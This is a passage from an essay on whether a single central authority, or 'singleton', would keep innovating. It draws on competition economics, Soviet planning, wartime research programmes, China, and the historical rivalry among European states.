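In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model in which competition can either increase or reduce innovation. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a firm with a one-step lead earns 100 and the laggard earns nothing. If level firms collude fully, each earns 50, so moving ahead and catching up each add 50. If they compete so hard that each earns only 10, moving ahead adds 90 but catching up adds only 10. Competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate and discourages laggards. Laggards still make some effort to catch up, because a firm that does may later take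 the lead.

Competition also changes how many industries are in each state. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to move ahead, so most industries stay level, and more competition would increase innovation. When it is intense, one firm soon takes the lead and the laggard has little reason to catch up, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation can therefore rise with competition and then fall, forming an inverted U. With other values for the size of each step and the ease of copying, it only rises or only falls.

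Aghion and colleagues looked for this curve in data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. Their measure of competition was one minus the average profit margin, so an industry whose firms kept 5 per cent of sales as profit scored 0.95. Across 354 combinations of industry and year, they found an inverted U that peaked near the median competition score of 0.95. As the model also predicted, firms differed more in productivity where competition was stronger, and the curve was steeper in industries whose firms were closer in productivity.

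Successful innovation can raise profit margins, so a simple comparison might confuse cause and effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy, including the privatizations of the Thatcher years, the European single market and Monopolies and Mergers Commission rulings against particular industries. The curve hardly changed. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

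The finding inspired a large literature, which Griffith and Van Reenen survey in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. But the result has differed across periods and countries. Juan Correa reanalysed the British data in 2012 and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a new appeals court for patents. Innovation rose with competition before the break, but he found no relationship afterwards. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi studied American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. The two incentives in the model are plausible, but the British curve can't be used to determine how much rivalry is best for another country or period. It is even less informative about an economy with a single producer, since half of the observations came from industries with margins of 5 per cent or less.

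### Opening Bell's patents

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly Bell, produced many inventions, including the transistor and the silicon solar cell. In 1956 Bell settled a lawsuit in which the government accused it of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. The settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents without royalties. Many of these patents were in fields unrelated to telephones.

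In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched Bell's patents with similar ones held by other owners to estimate what would have happened without the decree. They found that the decree led other inventors to produce 17 per cent more inventions building on Bell's patents, and that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. In the version published in 2020, they report that the increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications.

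That exception seems to have arisen because Bell kept its telephone monopoly and continued to buy equipment from its own subsidiary. Someone who used a free Bell patent to design a better telephone exchange would have had almost nobody to sell it to, while someone who designed a better hearing aid could sell it to the public. Access to knowledge seems to have helped mainly where newcomers could also reach customers.

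The decree is evidence about how existing inventions were used, but not about whether a competitive telephone industry would have invented the transistor sooner, or at all. Bell's secure income probably helped it pay for long research projects, as Schumpeter would have expected. The later inventors found uses for Bell's ideas that Bell had not pursued. A central authority could also give everyone access to its discoveries, and if it paid for research directly, it would not have to worry that free licences would discourage the next inventor. To get the full benefit, though, it would also have to let people use the discoveries to compete with its own services.

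### How bold an invention to attempt

In Arrow's example, the invention is fixed and the only choice is whether to pay for it. Callander and Matouschek (2022), in *The Novelty of Innovation*, let firms choose how far to depart from what exists. Products lie along a line, and each customer prefers a particular position on it. Firms know the quality of one existing product, and the further a new product is from it, the harder its quality is to predict. As Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2021), in *Arrow Meets Hotelling*, explain, the quality of a product at distance l follows a bell curve with

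mean = v₀ + μl and variance = σ²l

where v₀ is the quality of the known product, μ is the expected change in quality per unit of distance and σ² measures how uneven the technology is. A product four times as far away has twice the typical error. It is more likely to be a breakthrough and also more likely to be very bad.

Callander and Matouschek find that an independent entrant chooses a bolder innovation than an incumbent would choose for its own second product. Staying close to the existing product would let the entrant take more of the incumbent's customers, but it would also lead to a fiercer price war, and avoiding the price war matters more. An incumbent with two products sets both prices, so it has no price war to avoid. The difference disappears if firms can charge every customer a different price, because the entrant's two motives then cancel exactly. It returns if customers face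 switching costs.

Entrants are bolder, but they are less likely to displace the incumbent's product than the incumbent is with a new product of its own. They are also less likely to fail, probably because a very different product appeals mostly to different customers and can survive without beating the old one. In this model, competition adds variety but is not especially good at removing incumbents.

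If the incumbent can buy the entrant, the entrant does best by developing something the incumbent wants, which makes it more cautious than the incumbent would have been. Callander and Matouschek therefore favour strict limits on such purchases. In Letina's (2024) model, in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, however, a ban on acquisitions never increases innovation overall and may reduce it. In Acemoglu and Cao's model, in *Innovation by Entrants and Incumbents*, entrants attempt radical replacements while incumbents improve their existing products, and subsidies for entrants can slow growth by discouraging those improvements.

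These models mostly concern a single round of invention. In *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes*, Callander, Lambert and Matouschek model a long series of entrants, which is closer to the question of open-endedness. Each new firm can either fit its product between existing ones or go beyond the furthest of them. In medicine, for instance, a firm might develop another drug of a familiar type or try a new kind of treatment. The gaps between existing products gradually fill, so invention can continue indefinitely only if firms keep going beyond the furthest product.

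Firms eventually stop innovating. When a product at the frontier turns out badly enough, later firms expect products slightly further out to be bad too. There may be excellent products beyond this "technological valley", but the firm that crossed it would keep only part of the benefit, because others would soon follow. Innovation therefore ends even though no firm has excluded another. Callander and colleagues find that subsidies to just one or two firms are often enough to restart it. The authority paying them would need good reason to believe that the obstacle was the technology, rather than weak demand or an incumbent blocking its rivals.

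More intense competition makes the frontier relatively more attractive because firms want to escape crowded parts of the market. In simulations, it led to fewer but more valuable innovations. Rivalry can therefore push firms towards bolder projects, but some form of coordination may still be necessary to get them through a stretch of low-return work that none of them would take on for its own profit.

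### Racing to publish first

Scientists compete for credit, most of which goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied these races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team typically grows a crystal of the protein, collects data from it and fits a model to the data. Researchers deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of how fine the data are and how well the model fits them. These measures let Hill and Stein judge the quality of the work separately from its importance.

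They estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations it would receive, using only information available before the work began. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, they compared projects near the top of the range with projects near the bottom. About 10 per cent of the high-potential projects were in a priority race, compared with about 6 per cent of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

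Important proteins might be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at 4,219 structures from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared much less about being first, and 19 per cent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 per cent of the others. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. If unmeasured difficulty affected both kinds of team equally, competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and sped up high-potential projects by more than four months.

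Other scientists later repaired most of the damage, but they usually had to start again with a new crystal. The first improved version appeared after 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on which repeats they count and what each one cost. They treat the structural-genomics groups as a rough stand-in for a planner who wants knowledge and doesn't care who gets the credit. The comparison is imperfect because these groups mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

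Hill and Stein surveyed 8,237 researchers in structural biology and other sciences, and randomly varied how much competition they were told to expect. Those told to expect more competition planned to finish sooner in every field and planned fewer checks in most fields. In structural biology, an index of six planned checks fell by only 3.4 per cent.

Poor execution is different from a lack of new ideas, and Hill and Stein do not conclude that science should be less competitive. Races may lead scientists to work harder and disclose their results earlier. Losing a race is also less damaging than scientists may fear. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention.

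Structural biologists once had an informal rule that kept some of the benefits of racing without the haste. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it work out the structure without competition. Growing the crystal is the uncertain part, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one succeeds, more rivals add little except pressure to hurry. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce, but Hill and Stein suggest that a similar rule for when to stop competing could work in other fields where most of the uncertainty comes early.

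### What a singleton might protect

A singleton could resemble a merger of all firms. Federico, Scott Morton and Shapiro argue in *Antitrust and Innovation* that mergers between rivals tend to weaken the incentive to innovate, because the merged firm counts sales that one of its products takes from another as a loss. A singleton that ran the economy for revenue would have the same reason to hold back, so it would value the invention in Arrow's example at 1,625, while one that cared about everyone's benefit would value it at 3,250. The replacement effect therefore requires a decision-maker who loses something when the new replaces the old, as well as a lack of rivals.

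Even a benevolent singleton might include people who would lose from an invention. Suppose an invention would benefit the population by 3,250, cost 1,800 to research, and make a powerful ministry unnecessary. If those in charge count the loss of the ministry as a cost of 1,500, they will value the invention at only 1,750 and reject it. A ministry that controls all research in its field can refuse an invention for everyone, whereas a reluctant firm in a competitive market can refuse it only for itself.

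Companies have tried to solve this problem from within. In *The Other Disruption*, Gans (2016) writes that managers who fear a disruptive innovation often set up an autonomous unit to explore it, intending to bring the new technology into the main business later. He warns that this is harder than it sounds, particularly when the innovation threatens the way the company is organized. A singleton's autonomous laboratory could face similar resistance, because it might be free to build a prototype but still need the threatened ministry to adopt it.

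Letting outsiders in may work better than asking insiders to act against their own interests. Arrow defined monopoly by barriers to entry, and he considered a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge closer to competition. By that standard, a world government could have a competitive economy if new firms could use its discoveries, raise money and sell to the public without the consent of the organizations they might replace. The government could also run contests itself. In his comment on Arrow's paper, Hitch recalled that before the Second World War the US Army Air Corps invited companies to build rival prototypes and gave the winner a production contract.

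Allowing entry would increase both the number of attempts at innovation and the incentive to make them. The Mises Institute describes a model by Bento in which nobody knows how good a technological opportunity is until a firm tries it. The number of independent experimenters therefore matters apart from their incentives, so Hayek's argument about discovery applies to the economics of research.

Some inventions would threaten the singleton's goals. A cheap means of leaving its territory could weaken its control, and research into values might persuade its citizens that its purpose was mistaken. The singleton could judge such inventions accurately and suppress them for that reason. Opening the economy to new firms would not help, because the singleton would be both the incumbent and the authority deciding who may enter.

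## What did planned economies and state programmes invent?

In most of its economy, the Soviet state was the incumbent producer and also decided who could enter. Ministries owned the factories, central planners told each one what to make, and for most of the period nobody could legally set up a rival. The socialist countries of Eastern Europe adopted much the same system after the Second World War. The Soviet and Eastern European records show how invention fared when newcomers always needed the incumbent's consent.

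In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai used histories of technology to list around a hundred major innovations since 1917, the year of the Russian Revolution, and noted which country first brought each into wide use. Only one, synthetic rubber, came from a socialist country. Soviet factories began to produce it in 1932.

Kornai chose the items himself, and many are consumer goods, such as the tea bag and the Barbie doll. Soviet planners cared more about steel, machinery and weapons, so they would do better on a list of rockets and industrial processes, and Kornai himself made an exception for military technology. His method also favours countries that are good at selling. The Rubik's cube was a Hungarian invention, but an American toy company turned it into a worldwide product. Still, the list includes advances in computing and medicine that socialist governments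 also wanted, so a bias towards consumer goods can't explain the whole difference.

Even Soviet synthetic rubber came out of a contest. In 1926 the government, which had no natural rubber, offered a prize for a practical way to make a synthetic version, and the chemist Sergei Lebedev won.

### One improvement in one factory

In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the American economist Joseph Berliner traced Soviet factories' low rate of innovation to prices, the rules for making decisions, managers' incentives and the way the state organized industry. He could not visit the factories, so he studied a decade of Soviet newspapers, journals and official manuals. Kornai explains the low rate of innovation similarly but puts more weight on the absence of new firms.

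Suppose an engineer at a tractor-parts factory finds a way to harden gears so that they last twice as long and use 10 per cent less steel. The managers receive a bonus if they deliver the 1,200 tonnes of gears that the plan requires each year. Installing the new furnace would halve production for two months, so the factory would make only 1,100 tonnes and the managers would lose the bonus. The following year would be worse, because the same number of lighter gears would weigh only 1,080 tonnes. If the plan counted gears instead of tonnes, the factory might eventually exceed its target, but the planners could then raise the target.

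The furnace also needs an alloy that the factory has never ordered. *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1990) draws on Berliner to explain why this would worry a manager more than the technology itself. Planners set very high targets to make everyone work hard, which caused shortages throughout the economy. Managers spent much of their time chasing late deliveries, and once they had found reliable suppliers they were reluctant to change anything. They had almost no slack, the spare resources that let an organization survive while it works on something that has not yet produced results.

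Better gears would not bring in more business either, because the tractor plant has to accept the gears it is allotted. The engineer could appeal to the ministry, but the ministry has to meet the same output target. A research institute might test the process, though Berliner (quoted in Cocks 1978) saw the separation of such institutes from the factories as part of the problem. In a market economy, the engineer could offer the process to another company or start one, but under planning every other gear factory has the same kind of target, and starting a company is illegal.

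Kornai describes how the Hungarian engineer Marcell Jánosi designed a small computer disk in a hard plastic case in 1974. The managers of the state industry did not put it into mass production or keep up the patent, and Jánosi had no other way to bring it to market. Foreign companies later made a fortune from similar disks.

The Soviet Union had no shortage of inventors. Cook reports in *The Anomaly of Private Property in the Soviet Union* that between 1924 and 1991 the Soviet authorities granted fewer than a hundred patents that gave inventors control of their ideas, while foreign patent offices granted thousands to Soviet citizens. The domestic figure is low partly because Soviet law usually gave inventors a certificate and a payment instead of a patent. Inventors with a certificate could not decide who would use their inventions.

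Soviet economists knew about these problems. In 1962, Liberman suggested in *Liberman Proposal* tying bonuses to profit and letting factories charge more for new products while those products were expensive to make. Later reforms took up some of these ideas, but output targets still dominated. Alexander argues that this was because factories depended on one another's output, so planners could not tolerate a bonus scheme that encouraged factories to interrupt production. Even without competition, Soviet managers were under plenty of pressure, but it was to produce the usual goods on time rather than to develop new ones.

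### Poverty, war and closed borders

The Soviet Union differed from the United States in more than its economic system. It was poorer, and it lost about 27 million people in the Second World War. According to Alexander, defence took 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output in later years, and an even larger share of machinery and research. Rivalry with other states therefore helped deprive civilian industry of the resources it needed for innovation.

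Poverty alone does not explain Kornai's result well. East Germany and Czechoslovakia had been industrial regions with strong engineering traditions before they became socialist, yet neither contributed anything to his list. But both were small, and East Germany lost many skilled people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

Repression also cut inventors off from their colleagues. Berliner thought that restrictions on travel into and out of the Soviet Union were perhaps the main reason it was not among the leaders in high technology. A planned economy could in principle have open borders, so the lack of market competition did not cause this part of the damage.

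The record in ordinary industry was also better than Kornai's list suggests. Berliner (1992), in *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy*, cites a University of Birmingham study of products such as steel, chemicals and computers, which found that the Soviet Union was behind the West in most fields but that the gap did not widen between 1956 and 1976, a period of rapid Western progress. He cites an estimate that Soviet workers in 1975 produced 58 per cent as much as American workers, while Japanese workers produced 64 per cent and British workers 75 per cent. After allowing for Soviet workers' smaller amount of equipment, Soviet productivity was about 73 per cent of what a capitalist economy would have achieved.

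Much of the technology came from abroad, however. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* describes a Soviet strategy of concentrating on a few high-priority projects while importing large amounts of Western equipment and know-how. An economy can stay a constant distance behind a technological leader by copying it, but Soviet engineers would have had much less to copy if the whole world had run on the Soviet plan.

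### Thirty attempts at a new engine

Soviet weapons designers did much better, and they often worked as rivals. By the early 1930s, aircraft with piston engines and propellers were approaching their limits of speed and altitude, and nobody knew what kind of engine would come next. In *The Market for Inventions*, the economic historian Harrison used Soviet archives to trace about 30 major projects from 1932 to 1946 that sought a replacement. Seven were for rockets, ten for steam turbines and thirteen for jet engines.

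Stalin could not order the right engine, because neither he nor his officials knew which one it was. Designers knew more, but they disagreed and exaggerated the merits of their own ideas. The army and the aircraft industry both paid for research, which gave designers a choice of patrons; the engineer with the better gears had no comparable choice. If one level of government refused a proposal, its designer appealed to the next. Some began work without permission, using money meant for something else, then presented the early results to win official support. Arkhip Liul'ka, who built the first Soviet turbojet, spent three years lobbying for independent funding and even wrote to the prime minister.

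Only two of the thirteen jet projects had produced workable engines by 1946. The steam turbines failed, though engineers in Britain, France, Germany and the United States tried them too. Harrison regards such failures as part of finding out what works.

The officials found it much harder to stop projects than to start them. In Harrison's example, a project is expected to take two years and cost 100,000 roubles a year, with a 25 per cent chance of producing something worth a million. Its expected value is 250,000 roubles, more than the expected cost of 200,000, so the officials approve it. After two years, it has produced nothing, and they estimate its chance of success at 20 per cent. But another year costs only 100,000 and has an expected value of 200,000, so they continue. If they had known at the start that the project would take three years and cost 300,000, they would have refused it.

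Projects therefore kept their funding until somebody in power lost patience. During Stalin's purges, the police arrested the rocket designers Valentin Glushko and Sergei Korolev, and a court sentenced Korolev to ten years of forced labour. Both later helped lead the space programme. Harrison suggests that the danger may have discouraged people with little talent from hiding in a field where results took years to appear. But the state had no clear definition of failure, and it punished some of its best designers.

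Soviet designers stopped competing to develop a jet engine once British and German jets had shown what worked. Harrison (2004), in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, argues that the state let designers compete while uncertainty was greatest and went back to issuing orders once the uncertainty had gone. In 1946 Stalin told Soviet engineers to reproduce foreign engines. They quickly did so and then improved the designs, which Harrison thinks would hardly have been possible without their own years of experiment. Internal rivalry had produced engineers who understood the problem well enough to copy and improve a solution found abroad.

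Competition with foreign states also affected how the Soviet military bought its weapons. Alexander describes the Defence Ministry as a rare Soviet customer that could refuse poor goods. It kept its own inspectors in the factories, and its orders had first claim on supplies. Because its weapons might have to face Western ones, it had good reason to care whether they worked. This system was effective but expensive. American intelligence estimated that the cost of Soviet weapons rose 100 per cent over a decade, compared with about 15 per cent if the United States had made the same weapons. By the 1980s the system was also struggling with electronics, which required many specialized suppliers and could not be developed by giving one project priority over everything else.

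### Rivals in the moon race

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, sent the first person into space in 1961 and made the first soft landing on the moon in 1966. Competition with the United States explains much of the effort. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* calls the crewed programme essentially political and finds that a handful of party leaders controlled it through the 1960s to serve their aims at home and abroad.

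Rivalry among the Soviet design bureaus helped less when the goal became landing a person on the moon. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, Korolev and Glushko disagreed about fuel for the N-1 moon rocket, and in 1962 a commission chose a different engine designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov. Glushko did not accept the decision and joined another of Korolev's rivals, Vladimir Chelomei. In 1967 they won approval for a competing rocket, which the leadership cancelled soon afterwards. The American moon programme was more centralized than the Soviet one, which NASA (2013) describes as several efforts "viciously competing for funds and patronage".

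Other disadvantages might have been enough on their own to lose the Soviet Union the moon race. Its leadership approved a moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had announced the American one. Military officers considered the project a waste of money. To save time and money, the designers never tested the N-1 rocket's 30-engine first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed.

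The bureaus' rivalry had different effects because the problems were different. In the 1930s, nobody knew which kind of engine would work, and many small projects could explore the possibilities. By 1967, the moon rocket needed money and careful testing more than another design. Structural biologists used to compete to grow a crystal, then leave the winner to finish the work. That rule would have suited the moon programme better. The United States had concentrated its domestic efforts while competing with a foreign power. It lost interest soon after winning, and the last Apollo crew left the moon in December 1972.

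### Lysenko and the end of Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics had flourished with state support. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes a network of 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, which the British geneticist William Bateson saw in 1925. Nikolai Vavilov, who led the network, collected seeds from around the world to breed better crops.

*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the state then destroyed Soviet genetics. Stalin's seizure of peasant farms had led to famine, and the authorities wanted quick results. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, but the agronomist Trofim Lysenko promised them in two or three. He also claimed that chilling seeds before sowing would greatly increase harvests and cause changes that plants would pass on to their offspring. Experts recommended thorough tests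 first, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to use the method at once. By 1935 it had proved impractical and sometimes harmful, and Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure.

Most geneticists and agronomists opposed Lysenko. Of the 52 members of the national agricultural academy, 12 were shot on false charges between 1936 and 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Biologists nevertheless kept criticizing Lysenko, who denied that members of the same species compete with one another. They continued until August 1948, when he gave the main speech at a Moscow meeting of about 700 people that declared genetics a false science. Stalin had reviewed the speech beforehand. The state then banned genetics from research and teaching.

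The authorities had many independent judgements available and chose to override them, so Lysenko's rise was different from an honest mistake by a funding committee. Terror made it much worse. A planner who let critics keep their jobs would probably have discovered the failed harvests sooner, but would still have had to resist backing whoever promised the most. Lysenko told Stalin that a new wheat would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when the usual yield was 700 or 800.

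Soviet geneticists could resume their work only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, lost power in 1964. An unofficial ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. Foreign biologists had continued their research, and in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge. Soviet scientists could therefore build on foreign work when they returned to genetics. If one authority had shut down genetics research everywhere, they would have had to start again from whatever books and seeds survived.

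### Paying for several attempts at once

A central authority can also guard against its own bad judgement by funding several approaches. The United States did this during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor. Three ways of separating uranium competed with the plutonium route in what people called a "horse race", according to the Nuclear Museum. A review in May 1942 found no front runner and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

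In November 1942 the managers rejected the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that vibration kept breaking the test machines. The managers kept gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through very fine barriers, although it had not yet produced any uranium-235. They also built a plant that used magnets to separate uranium.

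Both plants were still in doubt well into 1944, so the army added a third method, which used heat, as a backup. OSTI reports that all three were needed to produce enough uranium for the war's only uranium bomb. The three plants cost about a billion dollars, roughly half of the whole project's spending. The other wartime bombs used plutonium, which also needed a second approach. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium would go off too early in the simple design they had planned. They could switch to a more difficult design, which squeezed the plutonium from all sides, because a small group had been studying that design since 1943.

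The Nuclear Museum notes that the US Army dropped its support for the centrifuge in January 1944. After the war, Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists developed a practical version, and centrifuges have since replaced the wartime methods because they use far less electricity. The Americans were right to drop the centrifuge if they wanted a bomb quickly, but the best method in the long run survived because another country later tried it.

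Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 and used a similar portfolio. It supported six main candidates, two for each of three techniques. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus to carry the instructions, while Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK used the protein itself. The government paid companies to start production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Pfizer paid for its own development but had an advance order of nearly $2 billion.

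American regulators authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. They authorized Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two never received American authorization, though AstraZeneca's was widely used elsewhere. Companies had delivered about 64 million doses by January 2021, short of the programme's target of 300 million.

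If each candidate had an even chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all six failing would be 1 in 64. But the risks were not fully independent, because all six candidates trained the immune system to recognize the same protein on the virus's surface, and a mistake about that protein could have made them all fail. The companies were also commercial rivals, competing for reputation and sales in a world market. Warp Speed is therefore better evidence that a government can coordinate competitors well in an emergency than that it can do without them.

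### Goals that nobody set

The goals of the atomic bomb, the moon landing, synthetic rubber and the Covid vaccines could be stated in advance, and everyone could tell whether a project had reached them. Most items on Kornai's list could not have been specified this way. No ministry could have set a target for the Barbie doll, and few people knew they wanted a personal computer before it existed. Planned economies did best when their leaders could name the goal, and finding new goals was what they did worst.

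Even Warp Speed depended on earlier work that was not part of any vaccine plan. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, spent years in the United States trying to turn messenger RNA into medicine. Funders repeatedly rejected her applications, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. She found a colleague willing to work with her, and their method later made the vaccines possible. Her case shows that many funders can all overlook the same promising idea, though having many funders gave her more than one place to try.

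Public money has nevertheless supported much research with unexpected uses. In *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues identified grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, that reviewers had ranked too low to survive a 40 per cent budget cut. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved since 2000 had patents citing research that such grants supported. A citation does not prove that the drug depended on the research, but the result suggests that a central funder's lower-ranked projects can matter a lot and that funding only the top-ranked ones would be risky.

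State research can also open up new fields when it leaves people free to find their own uses for the results. Gul (2026) points out in *The Innovation Blindspot* that the internet and email did not begin as commercial products. The US Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet, and its users soon made email one of its main purposes. The department did not have to foresee what people would do with the network, whereas Soviet planners usually demanded to know how a project would be used before they supplied money and equipment.

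### Direction and rivalry in China

China combines an authoritarian state with intense competition between firms. Gul thinks outsiders exaggerate the role of central planning. The state did not create the technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and its interventions have been as likely to hurt them as to help them. Like Silicon Valley companies, they grew with venture capital and gave early employees shares.

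Local governments also compete with one another. In 2020 the city of Hefei led a rescue of the electric-car maker Nio, investing about a billion dollars with its partners, while other cities backed other carmakers. An entrepreneur turned down by one city can therefore try another, which the Soviet gear engineer could not do. The central government sets broad goals, such as leadership in electric cars, and leaves many firms and cities to work out how to reach them.

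This arrangement can waste a lot of effort. Chinese commentators use the word "involution" for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead, and Gul describes it as an extreme form of capitalism. When many cities subsidize similar factories, the result may be price wars instead of new ideas. In 2025 the central government stepped up a campaign against such price wars. The campaign can protect profits that firms might spend on research, but it may also protect weak firms from better ones.

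China's success is hard to credit to its internal arrangements alone, because the country also learned from foreign companies and investors, sold to foreign customers, and had a strong reason to catch up with the United States. Gul's other examples raise the same difficulty. Singapore's government built up a venture capital industry with a billion-dollar fund and employs more than a thousand software developers. Its digital identity system works very well, but the country has produced fewer world-leading technology platforms than its peers. In South Korea, old conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai have kept moving into new industries without being displaced. Samsung was the second-largest maker of mobile phones when Apple announced the iPhone in 2007, and it overtook Apple in smartphones within five years. Samsung had little to fear from newcomers at home, but Nokia's collapse showed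 that a phone company could fail if it didn't keep up with foreign rivals.

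## Do societies without outside rivals stop innovating?

Many historians believe that foreign rivals kept early modern European countries inventive, as they may have kept Samsung. No ruler united Europe as emperors united China. The economic historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that Europe's "states system" helped explain why lasting economic growth began there. Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has extended the argument to technology and ideas.

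New technology nearly always has opponents, and rulers often have reasons to side with them. SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012) quotes Mokyr on two threats that made European rulers hesitate to do so. A rival nation might adopt the invention, and inventive subjects might emigrate if their ruler treated them badly. Large closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state had less to fear from either threat. Mokyr thinks they could make progress but not sustain it.

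### Somewhere else to go

In 1632 the astronomer Galileo published his *Dialogue*, which argued that the Earth moves round the sun. The Roman Inquisition banned the book the next year and confined him to his house for life. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr relates that smugglers took Galileo's books out of Italy to Protestant cities. A new edition of the *Dialogue* appeared in Strasbourg in 1635, and a Leiden publisher brought out the *Discorsi*, his last great work on physics, in 1638.

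The Inquisition had no power over the publishers in Strasbourg and Leiden. Europe's division therefore helped Galileo mainly by giving him other evaluators, though not necessarily more tolerant ones. Mokyr, quoted in The Roots of Progress, writes that the enemies of new ideas were as benighted in the sixteenth century as in the fourteenth, but found it harder to work together. Some were Catholic and others Protestant, and even the Catholic authorities could not agree on who was a heretic.

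Inventors also met resistance at home that they did not meet in other countries. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, describes the French gunsmith Honoré Blanc, who tried to make muskets from interchangeable parts in the years around the French Revolution. Other armourers, whose skill lay in fitting each part by hand, opposed him. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, had seen Blanc's work in 1785 and written home about it. American armouries later developed the method so successfully that people called it the American System. About fifty years after Blanc, Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine met similar hostility in France, and sewing machines were also better received in America.

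Blanc gained little from this, and the method took decades to mature. Still, French armourers could delay the adoption of interchangeable parts only in France. A worldwide guild with the same influence over a world government might have prevented it altogether.

The alternative place can be another region of the same country. In 1551 the English Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, and the authorities enforced the ban until the late eighteenth century. After that, the industry declined where workers organized their resistance well, as in the western counties, and grew in Yorkshire. But the regions shared a government that could ban the machine in all of them, and it did so for more than two centuries before repealing the ban in 1809.

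A strong central authority can also help inventors. Mokyr attributes Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution partly to a government that consistently sided with innovators, although resistance was common there too. In eighteenth-century Russia and Spain, central governments adopted modernization policies, but special interests undid them with the help of local authorities. Dividing power gives inventors more places to try, but it may also help their opponents obstruct them.

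### Cardwell's law

The British historian Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period", as HumanProgress quotes him. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law, but in his version a society will be technologically creative for only a short time "when left on its own".

The history of printing shows how people who gain from one invention can block later ones that threaten them. In the 1460s, scribes' guilds tried and failed to stop the printing press. The printers then formed guilds, which according to Mokyr were much more powerful and kept printing technology almost unchanged until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel legally prevented Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

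Each customer would have gained only a little from a better press, so few would have campaigned for it. A guild's few members each have a great deal to lose, and they are already organized. If they might lose in the market, they can appeal to the law or use violence instead. *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (Mokyr 1994) analyses this connection with politics, starting from the attempts of such groups to suppress successful innovations. These attempts do not always succeed. British handloom weavers rioted against the power loom in the 1820s without slowing its adoption, whereas farm labourers delayed steam threshing machines.

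Some resistance to new ideas is useful, because most are bad and trying them all would be ruinously expensive. But nobody can reliably identify the good ones beforehand. In a world of many states, a cautious government can refuse an invention and watch what happens to a neighbour that accepts it.

Even if each society is creative only briefly, innovation can continue as long as the lead passes from one to another. The motor car began in Germany, where blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors combined to slow its spread. By 1914, Germans made and owned far fewer cars than the French or the British. Britain had lost its general technological lead in the second half of the nineteenth century. Mokyr thinks resistance from unions and an educated class hostile to industry contributed to this, though he doesn't claim it was the main cause. Free trade limited the damage, since British producers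 could not shut out foreign goods, and immigrants such as Guglielmo Marconi brought new technology.

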